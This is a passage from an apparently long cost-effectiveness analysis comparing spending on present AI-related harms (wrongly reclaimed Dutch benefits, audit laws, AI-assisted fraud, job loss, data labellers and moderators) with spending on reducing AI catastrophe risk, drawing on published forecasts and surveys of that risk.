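The table values a dollar the same whoever loses it. Distributional weights correct for this by giving more weight to losses among poorer people. A common formula is

$$w=\left(\frac{\bar y}{y}\right)^{\eta}$$

where *y* is the income of the person who loses the money, *ȳ* is average income and *η* measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If *η* is zero, every dollar counts equally. If it is 1, a dollar is worth twice as much to someone on half the average income. The British Treasury's *Green Book*, its manual for appraising public spending, has used 1.3. The cost per life-equivalent is then the earlier figure divided by *w*.

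| Family's income | Weight at *η* = 1.3 | Cost, favourable case | Cost, unfavourable case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1 | $116,000 | $17 million |
| Half the average | 2.5 | $47,000 | $7.1 million |
| A quarter of the average | 6.1 | $19,000 | $2.9 million |

These corrections are large, but much smaller than the 150-fold gap between the two cases. Even the lowest figure, $19,000, is nearly four times the global-health benchmark. If everything else were as in the favourable case, a project for families on a quarter of the average income would need about an 80% chance of success to match the benchmark.

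When benefits are wrongly reclaimed, the money goes to other taxpayers, so standard cost-benefit analysis treats it as a transfer, with no net loss apart from side effects such as distress or eviction. With distributional weights, the net loss on each dollar is *w* − 1, because the family loses *w* and taxpayers on average incomes gain 1. If the whole loss consisted of wrongly reclaimed benefits, the favourable figure for families on half the average income would be about $80,000 instead of $47,000. For families on average incomes, preventing the transfer would have no value.

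The same weights must apply abroad. Someone who lives on a fiftieth of the average Dutch income has a weight of about 160 at *η* = 1.3. Distributional weights therefore make the work on benefits look better compared with most other spending in rich countries, but worse compared with giving cash to the world's poorest households.

### Indignity and unequal treatment

Financial losses leave out much of what the victims complain of. Rijksoverheid's *Alle gedupeerde ouders hebben de integrale beoordeling doorlopen* (2026) gives the Dutch state's minimum compensation as €30,000 per recognised parent, which covers material and immaterial harm, including distress. At the $250,000 per DALY used in this comparison, that equals about six weeks of healthy life, which seems very low for years under suspicion of fraud. If each family instead lost the equivalent of one healthy year, the favourable cost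 per life-equivalent falls from $116,000 to about $19,000, and the unfavourable one from $17 million to $1.4 million. Income weights no longer apply to these figures, because they measure health rather than money.

Unequal treatment is harder to include, because a DALY has the same value whoever gains it. If a kidney goes to a Black patient whom the old formula had wrongly delayed, and another patient with the same prospects waits longer, the total does not change. Someone who still thinks the correction was worthwhile has to put a value on fairness itself. Suppose a healthy year counts 1.5 times as much when it goes to a patient who had wrongly lost waiting time. The kidney policy would cost about $160,000 to $470,000 per life-equivalent, even if every extra transplant displaced someone else. The 1.5 is a moral judgement that no study of transplant outcomes could confirm.

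### Rules that cover every system

Audit laws don't require anyone to pick the right system in advance, but their benefits are even harder to measure. The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the EU AI Act estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. Organisations that use such a system would spend another €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight. The assessment did not estimate how many wrongful decisions the rules would prevent.

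Without the oversight, the upper figure is about $14,500 per system, again counting one euro as one dollar. To pass an ordinary cost-benefit test at $250,000 per DALY, the rules would have to save a total of about three weeks of healthy life among the people the system judges, which seems plausible for a system that decides thousands of benefit claims. To match a programme that costs $100,000 per life-equivalent, they would have to avert nearly six DALYs, which would probably require them to lead to the discovery of a serious fault. A funder who campaigns for such rules pays only part of their cost, but she should also count what the companies spend.

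New York City's hiring-audit law shows that a rule may change little in practice. Since July 2023, employers that use automated tools to screen candidates have had to commission a yearly bias audit and publish a summary. Wright and colleagues, in *Null Compliance* (2024), checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. Some of the others may not use such tools, and the law leaves employers much discretion over whether theirs count. Even a published audit does not show that anyone was treated more fairly, because the law requires employers to report differences between groups but not to correct them. Another dollar may therefore do more good if spent on investigating the 373 employers without a published audit than on one more audit.

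## What a dollar achieves against fraud and harm to workers

Fraud should be easier to evaluate than biased decisions, because victims report how much they lost, banks count the payments they stop, and governments publish what they spend on prevention. But money saved from fraudsters is not the same as good done, and correcting for the difference can change the estimate severalfold.

### How much fraud involves AI

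Americans reported $20.9 billion in losses to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025, 26% more than the year before. The FBI counted AI-related complaints separately for the first time. PPC Land, a trade site, reports 22,364 of them, with losses of $893 million, or about 2% of all complaints and 4% of all losses. People aged 60 and over filed 3,143 of these complaints and lost an average of about $112,000 each, compared with about $21,000 across all complaints.

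AI's true share is probably higher, because someone who has sent money to a cloned voice may never learn that it was cloned. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that the FBI warns its count could be too low, and that victims linked AI to only $632 million of the $8.6 billion lost to investment scams. The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, has tried to correct for unreported fraud. beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) gives the group's estimates as $148.2 billion for all online crime and $6.3 billion for AI-enabled fraud. Both are about seven times the FBI's figures, so they add nothing to what we know about AI's share.

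The FTC, the main US consumer-protection agency, puts reported fraud losses in 2025 at about $16 billion, up about 25%. Its database includes reports from nearly 180 sources, including other government agencies (The Spokesman-Review, *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*), so adding this figure to the FBI's total would count some losses twice.

British losses to payment fraud grew more slowly, rising 4% to £1.28 billion in 2025, according to FStech's *UK fraud losses rise to £1.28bn despite reforms*. But losses to authorised push payment fraud, in which criminals trick the victim into sending the money, rose 19% to £576.4 million. Australians reported losing A$2.18 billion, up 7.8%, though the ACCC, Australia's consumer regulator, says this is still 29.7% below the peak.

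If the funder counts only harm that AI causes, and AI is involved in 4% of fraud, a general anti-fraud programme costs about 23 times as much per unit of benefit as it would if she counted all fraud. Counting only AI-caused harm seems too strict, since losing a pension to a human voice is just as bad as losing it to an AI-generated one. The estimates below count all fraud, which favours spending on present harms.

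### What Australia gets for its money

Australia publishes both the costs of its anti-scam work and the savings it claims. Its National Anti-Scam Centre opened in July 2023 to share information about scams between government, banks, phone companies and online platforms. The national audit office (ANAO) lists A$58 million for the centre in the 2023–24 budget and another A$6.7 million two years later, with no funding guaranteed beyond June 2026. The total averages about A$21.6 million a year over three years.

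The National Anti-Scam Centre's best-documented work is removing scam websites. Its *Targeting scams* (2026) reports that the centre referred more than 8,400 web addresses to a takedown service in 2025, that 89.6% of them came down, and that this prevented an estimated A$89.4 million in losses. If that estimate is right, the removals alone prevented about A$4 in losses for every dollar of the centre's budget.

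The estimate uses the average reported loss per reported address, which comes to about A$11,900 for each site removed. That is almost exactly the average loss among people who reported losing money to Scamwatch, the centre's public reporting service. In effect, the centre assumes that each site would have defrauded one more person of the average amount. The figure could be too low for a convincing fake trading platform that is still advertising, but it is too high for a site that would have defrauded no one else, or whose owner put up a copy the next day.

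The national trend is encouraging but hard to interpret. Reported losses fell from A$3.1 billion in 2022 to A$2.0 billion in 2024, before the rise in 2025. In the first quarter of 2026, losses reported to Scamwatch were 17% lower than a year earlier, according to the National Anti-Scam Centre. The centre would only have to prevent about 1% of annual losses for the savings to match its budget. But banks introduced their own payment checks over the same period, and ANAO reports that the centre thinks some people may have tired of reporting scams.

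Australia's next measure, the Scams Prevention Framework, is much larger. Parliament passed it in February 2025, and it will oblige banks, phone companies and digital platforms to take reasonable steps against scams. The Australian Treasury (2024) expects it to cost an average of A$112.5 million a year over ten years, of which industry would pay A$102.1 million and government A$10.4 million. The Treasury considered the benefits too uncertain to estimate, so it calculated a break-even point. At A$16,000 per victim, the framework would have to prevent 7,028 losses a year to cover its cost. The Treasury gives that cost as 4.6% of the A$2.7 billion lost in 2023, but the correct figure is about 4.2%.

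The average loss now seems to be smaller. Australians filed 274,577 reports with a loss in 2025, averaging about A$7,900, so the framework would have to prevent roughly 14,200 losses, or 5.2% of the total. It may well do so, but this may be impossible to verify, because ANAO found that the Treasury had no plan to develop benchmark data and no arrangements for evaluating the results. The Treasury released the draft industry codes only in May 2026, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin (2026).

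The evidence that such measures work comes largely from companies reporting their own results. Commonwealth Bank says that its name-checking service, which warns customers when a payee's name does not match the account, diverted more than A$38 million in scam payments between March and September 2023. Australian banks put the cost of an industry-wide version at A$100 million. At the rate it reports, Commonwealth Bank alone would divert that much in about a year and a half.

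The Australian Treasury reports that customer verification saved A$11 million in three months at Commonwealth Bank and A$250,000 in fifteen months at Westpac. Commonwealth Bank's monthly savings are 220 times Westpac's, though both are among the country's four biggest banks, so they are probably not counting the same thing. Stopping a payment also doesn't always save the money, since a determined scammer can talk the victim into paying another way.

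Payment Expert (2026) reports that British banks prevented £1.68 billion of fraud, or 70p in every £1 attempted. The 70p figure is right only if attempted fraud excludes authorised push payments. If it included all £1.28 billion stolen, the figure would be 57p.

### Why a dollar of fraud prevented is not a dollar of welfare

Theft, like a wrongly reclaimed benefit, is a transfer of money. Someone who weighed the scammer's gain equally with the victim's loss would count only the side effects, such as distress, wasted effort and the cost of locks and checks. Cost-benefit studies usually ignore a thief's gains, which seems right for scams. Australia's foreign ministry is working with other governments against the trafficking of people into scam centres, where criminals force them to defraud strangers. Much of the stolen money presumably goes to the people who run the centres.

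Reimbursement is a transfer too. Since October 2024, Britain has required banks to repay victims of authorised push payment fraud in certain cases. The Payment Systems Regulator's *APP Fraud Survey 2025* (2025) describes the aims as protecting victims and making firms do more to stop the fraud. City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims* reports that victims got back £354.3 million in 2025, about 61% of the money lost. Computer Weekly cites a repayment rate of 88%, worth £173 million, but this must cover a narrower group of losses, since £173 million is 88% of only about £197 million.

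The second aim is harder to assess. Authorised push payment fraud in Britain rose by 19% in the first full calendar year of mandatory reimbursement, but we can't observe what would have happened without the rule. The consumer group Which? says the increase was particularly sharp in transfers within the same bank and transfers abroad, neither of which the rule covers. This is consistent with criminals moving to unprotected payments, although these kinds of fraud might have grown anyway.

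Some fraud in Australia may also have shifted from one type to another. Losses to investment, romance and remote-access scams fell by about A$160 million between 2024 and 2025, while losses in the "other" category rose by A$290 million. Changes in how banks reported their data could explain some of this. If half the fraud a programme stops happens elsewhere instead, the programme prevents half as much fraud as its own records suggest.

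Who loses the money also matters. First Nations people and Australians from culturally and linguistically diverse backgrounds reported higher median losses than other people. Older Australians are 17.1% of the population but account for 26.5% of the losses reported to Scamwatch. Many older victims have little chance to earn the money back.

### From scam websites to life-equivalents

Logarithmic utility assumes that losing 10% of one's income is equally bad at every income. For small losses, it gives the same distributional weights as the Dutch calculation with *η* set to 1. If someone with a yearly income of *y* loses *L* out of one year's spending, and average income is *ȳ*, the harm in average-income dollars is

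$$H=\bar y\,\ln\!\left(\frac{y}{y-L}\right)$$

The logarithm measures the victim's loss of welfare. Multiplying by *ȳ* converts this loss to dollars, because one more dollar raises the welfare of a person on average income by 1/*ȳ*.

An illustrative calculation for the Australian website removals uses the centre's assumption of one further victim per site. It also assumes that average income is $60,000 and that victims live on half of that.

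1. The takedown service removed about 7,500 sites, which saved 7,500 people from a loss.
2. Each would have lost A$11,900, or about US$7,500 at the exchange rate iTnews used.
3. The harm to each is $60,000 × ln(30,000 ÷ 22,500), or about $17,300.
4. Together that is about $130 million, or 13 life-equivalents at $10 million each.
5. The centre's yearly budget of A$21.6 million is about $13.6 million, so one life-equivalent costs about $1.05 million.

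If the victims have average incomes, the harm falls to about $8,000 each and the cost rises to $2.3 million per life-equivalent. If half the fraud moves elsewhere, both costs double. Counting distress lowers the cost. If each victim on $30,000 would also have suffered distress equivalent to losing one month of healthy life, preventing it adds almost 16 life-equivalents and reduces the cost to about $480,000 each, assuming none of the fraud moves elsewhere.

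The median loss reported to Scamwatch was A$400, far below the average, so a small number of people lose a great deal. The formula doesn't work when a loss exceeds a year's income, as when someone who lives on $30,000 a year loses $100,000 in savings. Spreading that loss over 20 years of retirement gives a harm of about $219,000, or $2.19 for each dollar stolen, which is close to the $2.30 in the main example.

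By the same formula, a $7,500 loss does $17,300 of harm to someone with an income of $30,000, but only about $7,500 of harm when a bank spreads it over many customers with average incomes. Repaying the victim achieves about $9,800 of good, even though it stops no theft. For a victim with an average income, the gain is only about $500. Australia's government has proposed automatic repayment of losses under A$3,000. SBS reports that these losses are a large share of claims but a small share of the money. Repaying them would help many people a little, but the case for insurance is strongest for the rare loss that ruins someone.

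The Australian removals prevented about $4 of losses per dollar spent, and fraud prevention in rich countries generally has to prevent far more than that to compare well with other spending. At $10 million of losses per life-equivalent, a programme whose victims have average incomes has to prevent $100 of losses per dollar spent to bring its cost down to $100,000 per life-equivalent, and $2,000 to match the global-health benchmark.

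The next dollar could do much more good than the average one. The centre is adding automated tools that can assess more than 60,000 websites a month, far more than it handled in 2025. Suppose that, with these tools in place, removing one more site costs $100. If each removal still saves one victim on half the average income, a life-equivalent costs about $58,000. If only one site in ten would have defrauded anyone else, and half of those victims would have fallen for a different scam, a life-equivalent costs $1.2 million. A funder could test this cheaply by delaying a random sample of removals by a few days and counting the reports that follow, though some people would lose money in the meantime.

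### Young workers and the cost of losing a job

The harm to workers is less clear-cut. A company that replaces a customer-service team with software may pass on the savings to its customers, who then gain part of what the workers lose. It is also hard to tell which job losses AI has caused.

The most closely watched evidence concerns early-career workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used American payroll records to compare occupations by how much of their work AI can do. They found a 13% relative decline in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations. Their August 2026 update, whose title begins *No Widespread Displacement*, puts employment among these workers 19% below that of their peers.

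Remote work is another possible explanation. Programming and customer support are heavily exposed to AI, but they are also easy to do from home, and a company whose experienced staff work from home may find it harder to train beginners. If that is the main cause, the gap would have opened even without AI. A useful test would compare jobs that are equally easy to do remotely but differ in their exposure to AI. A campaign to slow the use of AI at work would achieve little if AI isn't responsible, but a retraining programme could still help, since an unemployed graduate needs a job either way.

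The harm to each person depends heavily on age and circumstances. *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (Davis and von Wachter, 2011) found that American men let go from stable jobs in mass layoffs lost an average of 1.4 years of their previous earnings, in present value, when unemployment was below 6%, and 2.8 years when it was above 8%. *Job Displacement and Mortality* (Sullivan and von Wachter, 2009) estimated that a long-serving worker laid off at 40 loses 1 to 1.5 years of life expectancy.

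For a worker on $50,000 in a healthy economy, the lost earnings are $70,000, or 0.007 life-equivalents. The lost years of life are worth about 0.03 at the middle of the range, more than four times as much. Preventing such a layoff would save roughly 0.04 life-equivalents in total, so a programme would have to do it for under $4,000 to reach $100,000 per life-equivalent. The health estimate is weaker than the earnings estimate because it comes from Pennsylvania men in the 1970s and 1980s, many of whom had spent years in declining industries.

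A graduate who cannot find a first job probably loses far less. Oreopoulos, von Wachter and Heisz (2012), in *The Short- and Long-Term Career Effects of Graduating in a Recession*, found that Canadian graduates who entered a weak job market initially earned about 9% less. The gap halved within five years and disappeared after ten. For someone who would otherwise have earned $50,000 a year, the lost earnings add up to around $22,500, or 0.002 life-equivalents. To achieve a cost of $100,000 per life-equivalent, a program would have to remedy the entire loss for about $225 per graduate.

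### Retraining and wage insurance

Retraining, the usual answer to job loss, has a modest record. In *A Unified Welfare Analysis of Government Policies* (2020), Hendren and Sprung-Keyser compared 133 American policies by their marginal value of public funds, which is a policy's worth to the people it helps divided by its net cost to the government. The net cost subtracts any extra tax revenue and savings on benefits. Policies for adults generally scored between 0.5 and 2, while investments in the health and education of poor children averaged more than 5.

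At a ratio of 1, a dollar of public money gives recipients a dollar of benefit, so a life-equivalent costs $10 million if they have average incomes. If the trainees live on half the average income, each dollar counts double, and a life-equivalent costs $10 million at a ratio of 0.5 and $2.5 million at a ratio of 2. A private funder achieves slightly less per dollar, because the extra tax revenue goes to the government instead of her budget.

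The evidence for wage insurance is better. It pays displaced workers part of the difference when they take a new job at lower pay. The American version covered half the gap for up to two years, to a maximum of $10,000, for workers aged 50 and over who had lost their jobs to foreign trade. Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, compared people just above and below the age limit. Those who qualified went back to work sooner and earned more over the following years, and the extra taxes and lower benefit payments covered the programme's cost.

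Wage insurance may have no net cost to a government, in which case a cost per life-equivalent is not meaningful. A funder who pays the workers directly gets none of the taxes back. If the recipients live on half the average income and each dollar she gives leads to another dollar of earnings, her cost is $2.5 million per life-equivalent, or $5 million if earnings do not change. She would probably do more good by persuading a government to run the scheme, particularly since the American programme stopped accepting new groups of workers in 2022. But evidence from 55-year-olds displaced by trade is a poor guide to how wage insurance would affect 23-year-old programmers, and insurance based on previous wages does nothing for someone who has never had a job.

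Labour programmes also have a displacement problem. In *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2013) randomly varied the share of young, educated jobseekers who received help in different French towns. The programme helped participants find stable work, but partly at the expense of jobseekers who had not received help, and the gains had largely faded within about a year. Comparing participants only with non-participants in the same town would have counted the harm to non-participants as a benefit of the programme.

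### Data labellers and content moderators

A dollar does more for the workers who prepare data for AI systems and remove violent or abusive material, because many of them are poor. TIME magazine found in 2023 that Kenyans who labelled disturbing text for OpenAI took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour. Their employer, the outsourcing company Sama, was to receive $12.50 an hour under its contracts, though this also had to cover its other costs.

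Someone who works 2,000 hours a year at $2 an hour earns $4,000. With logarithmic utility, a dollar does 15 times as much good for her as for someone who earns $60,000, so giving her money costs about $670,000 per life-equivalent. That is a lower cost than anything above except the optimistic versions of website removal. However, giving cash to someone who lives on $1,000 a year costs $167,000 per life-equivalent by the same method.

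A campaign for better pay could do more than a direct payment if employers bear the cost. Suppose a $500,000 campaign has a 10% chance of raising the pay of 5,000 such workers from $2 to $3 an hour for two years. If it succeeds, the workers gain 24.3 life-equivalents and the companies' customers or owners lose 2, assuming they have average incomes. The expected net gain is 2.2 life-equivalents, at about $220,000 per life-equivalent.

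The employer could instead move the work to another country. A worker whose income falls from $4,000 to $2,000 a year loses more well-being than a worker whose income rises from $4,000 to $6,000 gains. The campaign would leave the original group worse off overall if more than about 37% of them lost their jobs, although the workers who got those jobs next would benefit.

For moderators, the worst damage may be psychological. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to American moderators who said the work had harmed their mental health, with at least $1,000 for each of more than 11,000 people. A few remedies are very cheap. Karunakaran and Ramakrishnan (2019), in *Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers*, showed reviewers at Google images in greyscale. This improved their emotional state, while blurring the images completely made the work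 harder. However, the study measured mood, and improving mood after a shift may not prevent lasting trauma.

Treatment might be a better use of the funder's money. If a course of trauma therapy costs $500 in Kenya and averts a quarter of a DALY, 160 courses produce one life-equivalent for $80,000. The cost and the benefit per course are both guesses. A trial among a few hundred moderators could measure both, and it would cost much less than most of the programmes in this comparison.

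### Rough costs for the break-even condition

The costs in the table can serve as *c* in the break-even condition. Most exceed $1 million per life-equivalent, and at $1 million even the lowest elasticity in the earlier table, 0.0001, gives a break-even probability of only 0.12%. The therapy figure of $80,000 raises it to 1.5%. All the costs are illustrative. They are based on $10 million per life-equivalent and an average income of $60,000, and the fraud figures include fraud that does not involve AI.

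| Measure | Cost per life-equivalent | Weakest assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Australian scam-website removal, whole budget | $1.05 million to $2.3 million | Each site would have caught one more victim, who then avoids other scams |
| One more website removal | $58,000 to $1.2 million | A removal costs $100 |
| Scams Prevention Framework | $2.4 million to $4.9 million | It prevents 10% of reported losses |
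| Retraining, for people on half the average income | $2.5 million to $10 million | Participants do not take jobs from others |
| Wage insurance paid by a donor | $2.5 million to $5 million | Each dollar paid adds up to a dollar of earnings |
| Pay campaign for data workers | $220,000 | A 10% chance of success, and the work stays where it is |
| Trauma therapy for content moderators | $80,000 | A $500 course averts a quarter of a DALY |

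## How likely an AI catastrophe is, and which probability the calculation needs

The funder gets *c* from estimates of what present-harm work costs. She also needs *p*, the probability of catastrophe. Published figures for *p* range from below 0.5% to above 50%, partly because people disagree and partly because they are answering different questions.

### Surveys of AI researchers

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023, about 15% of those they contacted. The survey was the third in a series from AI Impacts. Each respondent was asked at most one of three questions about AI causing human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

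| Event in the question | Median | Mean | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% | 1,321 |
| The same, within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% | 655 |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes extinction or disempowerment | 10% | 19.4% | 661 |

The last row is inconsistent with the first, because losing control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction and can't be more likely than all of them together. Naming a mechanism probably raised the estimate by making the danger easier to imagine. Wording can have a much larger effect. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of AI risk differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was asked. People who had seen the odds of other rare events gave much lower answers.

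AI Impacts published its next survey in September 2026, but collected the answers in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the median for the general question had risen to 10% and the mean to 18.3%. A quarter of respondents gave 1% or less and a quarter gave 25% or more, according to Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*

Who chooses to answer also affects the result. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of a leading AI association, declined an invitation to take the 2023 survey because he thought many of its questions took the viewpoint of people who already feared extinction, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. If other sceptics did the same, the figures are too high. But Portfolio notes that the latest survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, who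 now publish less. When the organisers of a Harvard event asked their audience the same question with the word "unimpeded" added, the median answer was around 50%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

A funder who thinks each respondent equally likely to be right should use the mean, because expected deaths rise in proportion to *p*. If one trusted expert says 0.1% and another says 20%, the expected probability is about 10%. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, calls means misleading when the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. He puts the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6% and thinks the true figure is more likely than not below 3%. Even if he is right, the funder still has to count the smaller chance that the risk is much higher. A better reason to distrust the mean is that a few careless high answers can raise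 it a lot, which is why some models shrink noisy estimates towards a more cautious starting point.

### Forecasters and company researchers

*Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg et al., 2023) describes the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. In it, 89 superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records on short-term questions, and 80 experts spent months trying to persuade one another. The median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100 and a 2.1% chance of killing at least a tenth of humanity. The median AI expert gave 3% and 12%, and the discussion hardly narrowed the gap.

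According to The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026), the philosopher Carissa Véliz thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth, but that such scattered predictions show how little anyone knows. The superforecasters' record on AI is weaker than their reputation suggests. The institute's 2025 review of the tournament's short-term questions found that they had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while the experts had given it 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. This doesn't prove that the superforecasters also underestimated the risk of extinction, but slow expected progress was one reason to think the risk this century was low.

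The institute then recruited 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks of structured debate. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024) report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the groups ended with median probabilities of about 20% and 0.12%, respectively, for an existential catastrophe by 2100. But when the question covered a thousand years and a wider set of bad outcomes, the medians were about 40% and 30%, so most of the dispute was about timing.

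A project involving Philip Tetlock, who pioneered the study of superforecasters, uses AI systems as forecasters. They put the chance of AI killing about a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050, according to Harford's *The problem with P(doom)* (2026). Researchers at AI companies have given much higher figures. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he personally puts the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He later added that the risk from current models is low, according to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*. The economist Charles Jones uses 1% as the baseline in his model of how much to spend on the risk.

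### How the forecasts change the verdict

If the $1 billion in the earlier example is one year's spending, the calculation needs a yearly probability. The table therefore spreads each forecast's risk evenly over the forecast's period. It then rearranges the break-even condition to give the cost of saving one life, *S* ÷ (*e* × *N* × *p*), counting every bad outcome as the death of all 8.2 billion people. These costs are illustrative, not published estimates.

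| Forecast | Chance per year | Cost per life, *e* = 0.01 | *e* = 0.001 | *e* = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters: 0.38% by 2100 | 0.005% | $250,000 | $2.5 million | $25 million |
| Tournament's AI experts: 3% by 2100 | 0.039% | $31,000 | $310,000 | $3.1 million |
| Surveyed researchers: 5% in 100 years | 0.051% | $24,000 | $240,000 | $2.4 million |
| Hubinger: 10% in 10 years | 1.05% | $1,200 | $12,000 | $120,000 |

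Catastrophe work is more cost-effective than the health charities, at $5,000 per life, only on Hubinger's forecast and at the highest elasticity. The review of the Dutch benefit system cost $116,000 per life-equivalent in the favourable case. At an elasticity of 0.01, catastrophe work is more cost-effective than the review on every forecast except the superforecasters'. At 0.001 this is true only on Hubinger's forecast, and at 0.0001 the review is slightly more cost-effective even on his. Australia's removal of scam websites cost $1 million or more per life-equivalent, and catastrophe work at an elasticity of 0.001 is more cost-effective than that on every forecast except the superforecasters'.

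Spreading the risk evenly probably understates it for the coming years. If the experts' 3% all fell within 20 years, the yearly probability would be about four times as high, and saving each life would cost a quarter as much. The risk could be even more concentrated. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models an 18-month sprint to very capable AI in which the danger rises so steeply that, if its final rate lasted a month, the chance of catastrophe in that month would be 70%.

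### Cutting a 5% headline to its preventable part

A probability that covers both extinction and outcomes people survive is too high to use for counting deaths. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describes the surveyed researchers' median as a 10% chance that AI "kills us all", though the survey question also covered disempowerment. In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (2026), Wennerberg quotes Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher, as giving "maybe 20%" for misalignment disrupting normal life within a year. The quoted figure includes death, enslavement and collateral damage such as major wars.

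Using only the probability of extinction can understate expected deaths, because it leaves out disasters that kill many people but not everyone. The superforecasters' 2.1% probability that AI kills at least a tenth of humanity includes about 1.7 percentage points for events short of extinction. If those events killed half of humanity on average, expected deaths would be more than three times those from extinction alone.

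Even a correct count of deaths includes some that no funder can prevent. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* uses two judgements from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group puts the probability of catastrophe at 75% if companies develop AI at full speed, and at 40% if companies must first make an evidence-based case that each step is safe. If both judgements are right, requiring that case lowers the probability by 35 percentage points, and a 40% chance of catastrophe remains.

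Suppose the funder starts from the surveyed researchers' estimate of a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe over 100 years and expects the field to spend $20 billion over the next 20 years. The shares in this calculation are invented.

1. If three-fifths of the 5% is extinction and the rest is disempowerment with survivors, 3% remains.
2. If half of the extinction risk falls within the 20 years, 1.5% remains.
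3. If a third of that would happen whatever safety funders did, for example because a government builds a dangerous system in secret, 1% remains.

At an elasticity of 0.01, the break-even probability against the health charities is 4.9% for these 20 years. The headline probability is just above that, but the preventable 1% is nearly five times too low. Against a programme that costs $100,000 per life-equivalent, the break-even probability is 0.24%. Both figures are well above that, so catastrophe work still has the higher expected value.

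A funder can easily count the third step twice. An elasticity for the whole risk is already lower because spending can't reduce part of that risk, so a funder who uses one should skip this step and use 1.5%. She needs the 1% figure only if her elasticity describes just the preventable part.

Low forecasts should be adjusted upward if they assume that somebody will pay for precautions. A commenter on Hanania's article suspects that some optimists expect governments to ban or restrict the technology. Their estimates would then be of the risk that remains after a successful campaign for such limits, and a funder could be wrong to conclude from them that the campaign isn't worth funding.

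### Why a higher risk need not mean more good per dollar

In the formula, doubling *p* doubles the good a dollar does if nothing else changes. But Vasco Grilo, who writes about charity effectiveness on the Effective Altruism Forum, sees no obvious link between the size of the risk and the value of reducing it. One reason is that a high risk that continues every year also shortens the lives the spending saves.

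Someone with 40 years left can expect to live about 39 of them if the yearly risk of catastrophe is 0.1%, but only about 9 if it is 10%, so preventing this year's catastrophe saves fewer years per person at the higher risk. The risk is 100 times higher, but at the same elasticity a dollar saves only about 23 times as many years of life. This doesn't apply if the danger is concentrated in a short period, after which survivors live out their normal lives. A continuing risk hardly changes the comparison with malaria nets, because it would also shorten the lives of the children they save. It does favour the benefit work, because a family whose payments resume this month gains straight away.

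The elasticity may fall too. If the risk is 10% a year because several governments are racing and none will slow down, another safety laboratory may make very little difference. In the example, the dollar would do less good in the more dangerous world if the elasticity there were less than 1/23 of its value at the lower risk. People who argue for more funding because they think doom is very likely therefore also have to explain what the money would change.

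### Whether these probabilities are too unreliable to use

Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, repeat an argument they first published in 2024. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and astronomers can estimate asteroid risk from physical models. Neither method works for extinction by AI, which has no past cases and no accepted theory, so forecasters must rely on judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor support forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises one of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panels. But they object that a number makes a guess look like a measurement, and they argue that a government must be able to justify burdensome restrictions to people who reasonably disagree.

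Such forecasts are very hard to test. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 100 independent disasters a 1% chance and another gives each a 0.1% chance. The probability that none of them happens is 37% by the first forecaster's estimates and 90% by the second's. So even if none happened, the 100 results would only modestly favour the second forecaster, and human extinction can provide at most one result.

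Tetlock's project also forecasts smaller, observable losses, such as a thousand deaths. Harford suggests that we might learn something about the larger risks from these forecasts, but that depends heavily on how quickly the probability falls as the death toll rises, which even good data on small disasters would not settle. Suppose AI has a 10% chance each year of killing 1,000 people. A billion deaths is six tenfold steps further up. If each step is half as likely as the one before, the yearly chance of a billion deaths is about 0.16%. If each is a tenth as likely, it is 0.00001%.

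Some researchers decline to give any figure. When the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk by 2050, three mathematics professors said 60% to 80%, some called it low, and others said too little was known to estimate it, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. But if a funder aims to do the most good, her budget implies a figure even if she doesn't state one. If she gives her whole $1 million to a benefit programme at $100,000 per life-equivalent, and she accepts an elasticity of 0.01 and field spending of $1 billion a year, she is acting as though the yearly risk is below about 1 in 8,000. This inference may not hold if she has other reasons for her choice, such as a duty to people whom the state has wronged.

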